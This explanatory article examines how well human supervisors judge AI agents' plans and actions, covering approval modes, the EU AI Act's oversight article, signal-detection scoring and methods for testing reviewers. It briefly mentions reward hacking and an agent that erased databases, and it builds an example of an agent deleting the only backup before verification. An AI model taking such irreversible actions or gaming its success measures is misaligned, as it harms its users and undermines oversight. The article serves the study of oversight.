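# Can a human supervisor judge whether an AI system's plans and actions are sound?

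## What a supervisor is asked to judge

Human oversight of AI agents means that a person accepts, rejects or corrects work that an AI system does largely on its own. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. The supervisor is the person who judges its work, such as a programmer reading the changes an agent made to a program or an office worker confirming a payment before it leaves the account. Agent developers build approval steps into their products, and the European Union has written human oversight into its AI law. Both depend on the supervisor being able to tell sound work from unsound work. The difficulty of doing so depends partly on what the agent does between receiving a request and reporting that it has finished.

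### An agent's run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, a software agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI, handles a request. A program combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it as text to a language model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. The model can also use a tool to write and update a plan, which lists the steps for the task in order.

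*How Claude Code works*, the guide to a coding agent made by Anthropic, another AI company, describes what might happen when a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result affects the next step, so the agent may depart from its original plan. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation approaches that limit, the program replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way. A supervisor who began by telling the agent to leave the billing records alone cannot assume that the instruction is still in the text an hour later.

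An agent's run ends with a report that is separate from the work. Bolin points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, while the closing message (for example, that it has added a certain file) marks the end of the turn. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to ways of running the company's agent, the agent stops working on an ordinary request when the model judges the task complete or needs more context. The supervisor therefore has to judge a closing message that announces success, as well as the work it describes.

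### What the supervisor sees, and when

Before the agent starts work, the supervisor may have a plan to approve. In Claude Code's Plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. While the agent works, the supervisor may also get permission prompts to allow or refuse individual actions before the agent takes them. The number of prompts depends on the mode. In Manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and command. In Accept edits mode, it edits files without asking but still asks about most commands. In Auto mode, a separate automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without consulting the supervisor. Auto is the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, so a user who keeps the default will decide on few individual actions.

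After a run, the supervisor must accept or reject it, and can look at the result, the closing message and the trace, which records the agent's steps, stated reasons and evidence. Code is an awkward case because it is both a product of the run and a set of instructions that will run again, perhaps for years, on data nobody had seen at the time of the review. Developers start supervising before the run. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the outcome.

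A refusal prevents less the later it comes. Rejecting a plan sets the work back a few minutes. Refusing an action leaves everything the agent did earlier in place, and rejecting a finished run may leave the supervisor with damage to repair. Some of that damage is easy to reverse because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. But according to Anthropic's guide, these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases, so a supervisor has to judge those actions before the agent takes them.

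### Soundness, and a database that moves house

A plan is sound if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent can carry out every step when it reaches it.
2. The steps together achieve the goal.
3. The agent breaks no limit on the way.
4. The assumptions behind the plan are true.

A plan can look ordinary and still fail, as a constructed example shows. A company wants an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The old database is the only backup, and company rules require that a copy known to be good exist at all times. Staff have promised not to change any records during the move. The agent proposes to copy the data to the new server, switch users over to it, delete the old copy, and then verify the new one.

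Each step looks sensible on its own. The company asked for the copying and switching, deleting the old copy avoids leaving customers' details on a machine nobody looks after, and verification is good practice. But the order is wrong, because the agent deletes the only backup before anyone has checked the new copy. If the copying tool skipped a table, the verification will reveal the gap only after the missing data has been deleted.

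Deleting the old records before verifying the new copy breaks the company's rule, and therefore the third condition, even if the copy later turns out to be perfect, because nobody knows that yet. The plan may also fail the first condition, because a thorough verification compares the new records with the old ones, which are gone by the fourth step. The agent can still check that the new database opens and answers queries, but that is a much weaker test. Making verification the second step fixes both problems without adding or removing a step. A computer can check such an ordering rule once somebody has written it precisely.

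A supervisor who reads the whole plan can see the order of the steps and only has to notice if it is wrong. A permission prompt may show much less, such as a single request to delete the old database. Deleting it is right only after the verification, but the request looks the same either way, so the supervisor has to know what has already happened. The fault may be harder still to spot in a finished run, since the last entry in the trace could be a successful verification. If the agent has put the four steps into a script, the supervisor has to find the fault in the code, where a line that ignores copying errors could sit just above the line that deletes the database.

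Some real incidents have been more serious than this example. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, erased databases. They count this among the irreversible errors that make oversight of agents a priority.

### Why a good result is not enough

The unsound plan may well succeed, because copying tools usually work. If this one does, the users notice nothing, the late verification passes, and the agent truthfully reports at the end that the new database is complete. A supervisor who judged the run by its result would accept it, and might let the agent follow the same order of steps next month with a less reliable tool.

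Everyone involved can also act reasonably on the evidence they have and still lose data. Suppose the supervisor spots the fault and has the agent verify before it switches and deletes. The supervisor also asks whether anyone is still changing the records, and the database administrator says no. Both have forgotten an automatic job that imports new orders every night. The job runs between the verification and the switch and writes forty orders to the old database. The agent then deletes that database, and the company loses the orders.

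By the definition above, the corrected plan was also unsound, because one of its assumptions was false. Soundness is in this respect a stricter standard than reasonableness. Logicians similarly call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound only if the premises are also true. A careful supervisor will therefore sometimes approve an unsound plan without being at fault. Anyone scoring supervisors needs ground truth, an independently established answer to whether the work is sound, and can't substitute the supervisor's diligence or a good outcome for it.

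An agent with a sound plan may still do something else once it has started. Dhanorkar and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that users of agents have to assess the actions as well as the outputs. One reason they give is "reward hacking", in which a system satisfies the measure of success in a way its designers did not intend, so it can produce a right output for the wrong reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure how many errors such a review would miss.

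For some jobs, the result is nearly all that matters. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was content to let an agent work without restraint on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. If the prototype works during the demonstration, how the agent built it matters little. The process matters far more when an action is irreversible, as with the database, or when people will rely on the same process again.

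### What an approval step is worth

The agent's accuracy and the supervisor's ability to judge plans are separate, and both affect how many unsound plans run. A more accurate agent therefore does not make the supervisor's ability less important, and adding a supervisor does not by itself make an agent safe. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 10 are unsound. Without a supervisor, all 10 unsound plans run. The same 10 run if a supervisor approves everything, and the company has also paid for the supervisor's time. If the supervisor rejects six of the 10, four run.

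Now suppose the developers improve the agent until only five plans in 100 are unsound, and the supervisor, reassured by its record, rejects just one of them. Four unsound plans run, exactly as before. In general, if *N* is the number of plans, *b* the share of them that are unsound and *d* the share of unsound plans that the supervisor rejects, then

unsound plans that run = *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*).

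Tests of the agent can estimate *b*, but they give no information about *d*, which depends on the supervisor, what they can see and how much time they have to review it. A high *d* is also not enough to make a supervisor useful, since someone who rejects every plan stops all the work along with the errors.

An approval step is worth only the errors it stops, minus the time it takes and the sound work it blocks. A company can easily lose sight of this, because it is easier to document that an approval step exists than to document its effect. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks for this gap. The frameworks, the most prominent of which is European, list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

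### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its provision on human oversight covers "high-risk" systems, so it applies to an agent that moves a database only if the Act classes that agent as high-risk. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider (broadly, the company that develops the system or markets it under its name) builds some measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place.

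The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

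For the database, the last two abilities would let the supervisor refuse the plan or halt the run before the deletion. This does not help a supervisor who has not noticed that the steps are in the wrong order. The abilities to understand, monitor and interpret are more relevant to noticing the error, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the clause on it concerns only awareness of the tendency. A person can know that people trust machines too much and still approve the next plan without reading it.

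The Article prescribes a particular form of checking only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

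None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The legislators said they postponed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late.

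Standards for human oversight will be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies two unsolved problems: how to define "effective" oversight, and how to decide when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system's limitations well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but to find out whether a supervisor would press it at the right moment, an examiner has to test them on a mix of sound and unsound work and know which is which.

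## How a supervisor's judgement is measured

On a test that mixes sound and unsound work, a supervisor can score well under several obvious scoring methods without reading any of the work. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides better methods. Such decisions include whether a faint tone was played or whether a face is familiar. According to *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), the theory took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statisticians and psychologists arrived at the same way of measuring these decisions.

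Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Detection depends on the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can detect errors, and on their response bias, which is how readily they report an error once they see some evidence of one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, which poor attention, motivation or training can hamper. A supervisor may therefore let an error through because they noticed nothing, or because they thought what they noticed was too slight to stop the work. Training might help in the first case and a change of instructions in the second, so it is useful to measure sensitivity and response bias separately.

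### Four outcomes

A review can end in four ways:

| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound work | Error caught | Error missed |
| Sound work | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of unsound items that the supervisor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they reject. The acceptance rates follow from these two, since a supervisor who rejects 60% of the unsound items accepts the other 40%.

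Companies more often have an approval rate, which combines the two rows. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone cannot show whether users are judging the commands. If 3% of the commands were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 97%, and so would someone who refused 3% at random.

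Percent correct can also mislead. If one plan in 100 is unsound, a supervisor who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A colleague who catches the unsound plan but wrongly rejects four sound ones scores only 96%, despite being the only one of the two to stop an error. If the test includes only unsound plans, a supervisor who rejects everything scores 100%. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common error in research.

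### Separating skill from leaning

Using equal numbers of sound and unsound items removes the reward for approving everything, but percent correct can still rank supervisors wrongly. Signal detection theory explains why. It assumes that each item gives the supervisor a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Unsound items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. For example, a sound plan with an unfamiliar command may look worse than an unsound plan whose steps are all familiar. The supervisor sets a threshold and rejects any item whose impression is stronger than that.

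In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from sound and unsound items form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the response bias, written c:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

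The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have the function built in.

A supervisor who cannot tell sound work from unsound work has a d′ of 0, no matter what share of the work they reject. If rejecting unsound work counts as detection, a positive c means the supervisor leans towards accepting work, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting it.

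Wixted's example of two people taking a memory test also applies to two supervisors. One rejects 84% of unsound plans and 16% of sound ones. The other rejects 98% of unsound plans and 50% of sound ones. On a test with equal numbers of sound and unsound plans, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the first looks more skilled. But both have a d′ of about 2, which means they are about equally good at telling the plans apart. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second, because the second is much more willing to reject a plan.

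The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because a bell curve never ends and so z has no finite value there. Wixted gives a standard correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*N* and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/*N*, where *N* is the number of items of that kind. A supervisor who approves all of 25 sound and 25 unsound plans then gets 2% for both rates, so d′ is 0 and c is about 2, which describes fairly well someone who approves everything.

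Readers who compare experiments have to check how each one defines a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. Swapping the labels like this leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a leaning towards acceptance gives a negative c.

### An example from programming

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, short lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. The detection rate is therefore 49%, and the false-alarm rate is 26%, the share of correct assertions that they rejected. Since z(49%) is about −0.03 and z(26%) about −0.64,

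d′ = −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.62

c = −½ (−0.03 − 0.64) ≈ 0.33

(The results use unrounded values of z.) A d′ of 0.62 is weak, less than a third of the value for the two supervisors above, and the positive c means the programmers leaned towards acceptance. They still did better than chance, which the 49% alone does not show. Someone tossing a coin would also have rejected half of the correct assertions, while the programmers rejected about a quarter.

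The calculation pools all the participants' answers as if one person had given them, which can distort d′. If the two supervisors with a d′ of 2 judged the same number of plans and an analyst pooled their answers, the detection rate would be 91% and the false-alarm rate 33%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The pooled figure is lower than either supervisor's own d′ because their thresholds differ. The programmers' individual values may vary widely around 0.62, and their average may be somewhat higher.

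### When a tool moves the threshold

Changing how software presents its output can alter c while accuracy stays about the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw an AI recommendation, either by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

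Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so a company comparing only accuracy would have missed the change in c. In all three groups that saw a recommendation, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone, which means that people in these groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. In the group that explored without a recommendation, c did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

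In this experiment, a hit meant finding a theme, so the result does not show that recommendations make people accept more of an AI system's errors. The two phases had ten trials each, too few to estimate any one person's threshold precisely. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect people, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. But their participants were lay people recruited online, and professional investigators might behave differently.

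A leaning towards acceptance is not always a fault. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of work that is unsound (*b*, as before), and on the cost of each mistake. Write *M* for the cost of letting an unsound item run and *F* for the cost of refusing a sound one. Under the assumptions of the theory, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − *b*) × *F* / (*b* × *M*)] / d′

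If one item in 100 is unsound, a neutral threshold of 0 is best only when a missed error does as much harm as 99 needless refusals. Where errors are easy to undo, the supervisor should lean towards acceptance. Deleting a company's only backup may well do more harm than 99 interruptions, so there the supervisor should lean towards refusal. Because the formula for the best threshold divides by d′, a supervisor who can hardly tell sound from unsound work should lean further in whichever direction the balance of harms favours, since they learn little from examining the work.

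### When unsound work is rare

Rare errors also change what a refusal means. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, to a supervisor who refuses 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of harmless ones:

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.4 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Harmless | 29.7 | 960.3 | 990 |

The rates are illustrative. In an Anthropic experiment, 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command, while in real use, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody knows whether the same people would show both rates.

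This supervisor stops about 30 harmless actions and between one and two dangerous ones, so fewer than one refusal in 20 prevents harm. The supervisor is still right about 96% of the time, but someone who approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

The two rates give a d′ of 0.78 and a c of about 1.5. By this measure the imaginary supervisor tells good from bad slightly better than the programmers did, even though the programmers caught more than three times the share of errors. The supervisor catches a smaller share because the threshold for refusing an action is so high that hardly any action exceeds it. If a company ordered the supervisor to be stricter and d′ stayed the same, catching half of the dangerous actions would mean refusing about 22% of the harmless ones, or some 215 needless refusals to stop five dangerous actions. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the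 company has to raise d′, perhaps by giving the supervisor better information.

Laboratory tests tend to hide this problem because experimenters usually include many errors so that they have enough to count. If 500 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same supervisor would refuse 68 dangerous and 15 harmless ones, and more than four in five refusals would be justified. Supervisors may also catch a smaller share of dangerous actions outside the laboratory, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

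### Confidence

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. It matters because a supervisor who knows when they are unsure can ask for help. If a supervisor claims to be 90% sure of each of 100 judgements, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the supervisor is overconfident.

A supervisor's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help anyone decide which plans need another look. A supervisor who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every judgement is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use those reports to tell the right judgements from the wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) separates calibration from the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones by confidence. It notes that simple rescaling afterwards can often fix calibration but not the ranking. The paper is about the confidence of AI systems, but the same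 distinction applies to people. An examiner can correct for a supervisor who is always 20 points too confident, but if the supervisor is equally confident in every judgement, no such correction can show which ones are more likely to be wrong.

The programmers' confidence in the assertion experiment gave no such warning. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. A manager who sent only the low-confidence reviews to a second programmer would therefore have caught few of the mistakes. The ratings do not correspond to percentages, so they do not show exactly how overconfident the programmers were.

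Confidence ratings can also improve the measurement of sensitivity. If supervisors rate how likely each plan is to be unsound, an examiner can calculate the shares of unsound and sound plans that would be flagged at each threshold and plot one against the other. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsound plan gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. Wixted points out that this measure does not rely on the assumption of bell curves of equal width, which real data often violate.

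### Reliance on AI advice

Much of the older research studies AI systems that advise people who make the final decision, such as a program that suggests whether to grant a loan. The ideal in this field is "appropriate reliance", which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define as following a recommendation if and only if it is correct. They note that people in experiments often fail to do this. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

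*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure that doesn't account for whether the AI was right. Many also asked participants how much they trusted the system, but people can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

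A correct final decision has a similar ambiguity, since the person may have examined the advice or may just have held the same opinion already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by using what people decide before they see the advice. Their two measures use only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong person and a right AI in which the person switches to the right answer.
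- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right person and a wrong AI in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose someone decides 100 cases and then sees the AI's advice. In 20 cases they were wrong and the AI was right, and they switch to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 60%. In 10 cases they were right and the AI was wrong, and they keep their own answer in seven of them, so their relative self-reliance is 70%. The other 70 cases are not counted, because when the person and the AI agree, we can't tell whether the person examined the advice.

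The cases these measures leave out may be the most dangerous ones for someone supervising an agent. When the supervisor and the database administrator both forgot the nightly import of orders, they shared the agent's false assumption, so neither measure would have recorded the mistake. The method also requires an independent first answer. That is easy to get for a loan decision but not for an hour of an agent's programming, because the supervisor delegated that work to avoid doing it. The measures fit better when a second AI system reviews the agent's plan, because the supervisor can judge the plan independently, read the reviewer's verdict and then decide again.

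*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a standard for how well the person could have done. It compares their actual decisions with the best decisions possible from combining their own prediction with the AI's recommendation. If the person knows nothing that the AI has missed, even the best combination will be no better than the AI alone, so a disappointing result does not prove that the person reviewed carelessly.

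### Finding the fault

A supervisor can reject unsound work without finding the fault in it. Someone who rejects the database plan because they dislike the copying tool gets the same credit as someone who notices that the agent deletes the old copy before verifying the new one. The company benefits in both cases, but only the second supervisor is likely to catch the same fault again.

Examiners can therefore ask where the fault is, why it matters and how to correct it. This also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A person who rejects half of all plans at random catches half of the unsound ones, but if they must also name the faulty step in a four-step plan, they succeed only one time in eight. However, these answers are harder to mark. In the database plan, one supervisor may say that the deletion comes too early and another that the verification comes too late, and both are right. Explanations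 need a human marker, preferably two who work independently, while an examiner can often check a corrected plan by running it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, divided reviewing into stages. In their experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that delivered correct code, code that passed a set of hidden checks but had a silent defect, or code that visibly failed those checks. The researchers examined whether each person went beyond surface checks to evaluate what mattered for the task, detected the defect and fixed it. Some people missed silent defects because their own generic checks could not expose them. Others had evidence of the defect but misread it. Scoring only whether people accepted the code would group them together, although the first group needed a better test and the second needed help reading the result.

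The same researchers also recorded gaze, heart activity, mouse movements and keystrokes. Such records cannot replace a score for the judgement itself. In interviews before the experiment, one user described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly gave answers like "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". This user would look engaged in an activity log, while someone who reads a plan in silence for five minutes might appear to be doing nothing.

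### Seeded and natural errors

All these scores depend on knowing which items are unsound. A seeded error is one that the experimenter adds on purpose, for example by moving the verification step to the end of a sound plan. The experimenter then knows where the fault is and can show the sound version to other participants, so the two groups see plans that differ only in that fault.

Seeded errors may be unlike the ones that agents make. An experimenter looking for a clear example may choose an error that is too obvious, while one trying to make the test hard may invent an error that no agent would make. Plans may also contain faults that nobody intended. If a supervisor spots one in a plan that was meant to be sound, the test records a false alarm even though the supervisor is right. Experimenters can reduce this risk by having people who did not write the plans review them before the test.

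Natural errors come from the AI system itself, so they are realistic, at least for that system. Kaufman and Murali used assertions that two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, had written for earlier research. Newer models may make fewer or different mistakes, so a set of natural errors can go out of date. Someone also has to establish which outputs are wrong, which limits the choice of tasks. The researchers started with 164 programming problems and kept the 29 that had both a correct and an incorrect assertion and were neither trivial nor too long. They then removed three that turned out to be ambiguous, leaving 26. Removing ambiguous problems makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also excludes cases that supervisors meet at work, where nobody is sure what the program should do.

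Some judgements have no correct answer until someone chooses a standard. Langer and colleagues show this for unfairness, where an output may be fair by one definition and unfair by another. An overseer who uses a different definition from the examiner will appear to have poor sensitivity even if they apply their own perfectly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* lists missing ground truth among the obstacles to testing overseers for legal purposes, along with expense, uncertainty about whether results from one workplace apply to another, and the question of whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. It also considers using a checklist, which is cheaper but does not test whether an overseer can find an error.

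Participants in an experiment may read more carefully than usual because they know somebody is watching. They may also read less carefully because they lose nothing if the imaginary database disappears. These effects may not cancel out. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. These experiments are weak evidence of how well a database administrator would review a migration of their own company's records.

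Tests of single supervisors also tend to be too short. If a person catches 10 of 20 unsound items, their measured detection rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Longer tests tire people. Kaufman and Murali gave each programmer ten assertions because participants in a pilot study began to lose attention beyond that number. About five of the ten were incorrect, so one lucky guess changes a programmer's detection rate by about 20 percentage points. That is too imprecise to certify an individual, though the experiment can still describe the group.

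### Sandwiching

Some supervisors must judge work they could not have done themselves. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this that became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which an AI system is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less expert group works with the system and tries to reach correct answers without consulting the experts. The experts then supply the ground truth.

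Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2022. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions, some about a long text they had too little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did better than both the assistant alone and people without it. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of a panel of experts, which made scoring cheap but restricted the test to questions with one agreed answer. Participants also chose from a list of possible answers, which gave them more help than a supervisor gets from an agent's finished work.

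The models in that experiment are long out of date, and its scores are little guide to supervising current agents. Later experiments on debate still use a similar design. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who is not allowed to read the text in question, while the experimenters know what it contains.

Hiding information from a judge avoids the need for an AI system that is weaker than the experts, but the ignorance it creates is artificial. The judge would understand the hidden passage if someone quoted it, whereas an office worker supervising a database migration may see every command and still not understand what it does. Help that works for the judge may therefore fail for the office worker.

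Expert answers are an imperfect ground truth. Experts disagree, and a majority vote can make a disputed item look certain. As AI systems improve, experts also reliably outperform them on fewer tasks. Researchers then need problems whose answers they can confirm in some other way, such as by running a program or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Results on these problems may not carry over to work that is harder to confirm.

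### Test items hidden in live work

An employer can avoid some of the artificiality of a laboratory by slipping test items into ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the software shows that the threat was artificial. Screeners know about the tests but not which bag will be next, so they cannot save their attention for a scheduled test. Since almost all real bags are harmless, the share of ordinary bags they flag gives a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate.

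For an AI agent, the employer could occasionally replace a harmless request with a dangerous one. Anthropic's experiment did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. Approving the command was harmless because only the displayed text had changed, and a live test would need the same protection.

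The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not that it was about how they responded to prompts, so they were less likely to be unusually vigilant. However, they were not working on their own projects, and some may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such prompts with its own automated check, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

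With more than a thousand testers, the group's detection rate is fairly precise, at roughly 12% to 16%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that every tester notices about one in seven such commands, or that one tester in seven notices all of them. An employer would improve the prompts for everyone in the first case and choose different reviewers in the second. The correction for extreme rates does not help distinguish the two, because with a single item it turns both a catch and a miss into 50%.

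More test items would settle the question, but they would also change the work. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 actions a week and one of them is dangerous. Adding five test items raises the base rate from 1% to almost 6%, so the employer learns how well the supervisor does when danger is nearly six times as common as usual. Adding only one a week still doubles the base rate, and collecting 20 observations then takes almost five months, by which time the agent has probably changed. Supervisors may also learn to recognise test items by their odd wording, as airport screeners might recognise an inserted image by its unnatural edges. Their detection rate would then rise even though they were no better at stopping actions that are really dangerous.

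## What makes a plan or an action checkable

A supervisor's sensitivity depends on the work as well as on the supervisor. The same person may spot an error in a short plan that includes reasons but miss the same error in a long script. Checkability is how much less effort it takes to verify a piece of work than to produce it, and the people who design or instruct an agent can often increase it.

### Finding an answer and checking one

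Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 attempts if you divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Many proposals for supervising highly capable AI systems rely on a gap of this kind. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes the proposals' common hypothesis as the idea that it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one.

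Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it if the answer comes with nothing to check. Showing by division that 8,053 is prime takes 24 attempts, and someone who hears only the conclusion has to repeat them all unless they are also given a shorter proof. Claims that something does not exist often have the same problem. To confirm that "no other program writes to the old database", a supervisor would have to go through every scheduled job and every program with access. Nobody did this, so the nightly import of orders went unnoticed.

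Checking can also take longer than doing the task. An agent can delete a database with one command, but finding out whether anyone still needs the database may take a day. A programmer who could solve a problem with 20 lines of code in ten minutes may need an hour to understand the 200 lines an agent wrote instead, and would do better to write the code themselves.

Research mathematics now has the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to put it into a form that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument about two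 months later. The model's hours and the mathematicians' hours can't be compared directly, since the model may run on many chips at once. But the supply of mathematicians limits how much of this work people can check.

### Validating a plan step by step

For some plans, a computer can do the checking. Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, describes the world as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial facts to a goal. To validate one, a program simulates it:

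```
state ← the initial facts
for each step of the plan, in order:
    if a precondition of the step is false in state:
        reject the plan and report this step
    change state according to the effects of the step
    if state breaks a limit:
        reject the plan and report this step
if the goal is false in state:
    reject the plan
otherwise:
    accept the plan
```

The most basic version of the procedure tests only the preconditions and the goal. Adding the test of limits covers the first three of the four conditions for a sound plan. The procedure cannot test the fourth, that the assumptions are true, because it takes the initial facts and the descriptions of the actions as given.

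Someone has to describe the four actions before running the database plan through the procedure. Copying requires the old copy to exist, switching requires a new copy, verifying requires both copies so they can be compared, and deleting the old copy requires that users have already moved to the new server. The goal is for users to work from a verified new copy and for the old one to be gone. The limit is that a copy known to be good must exist at all times.

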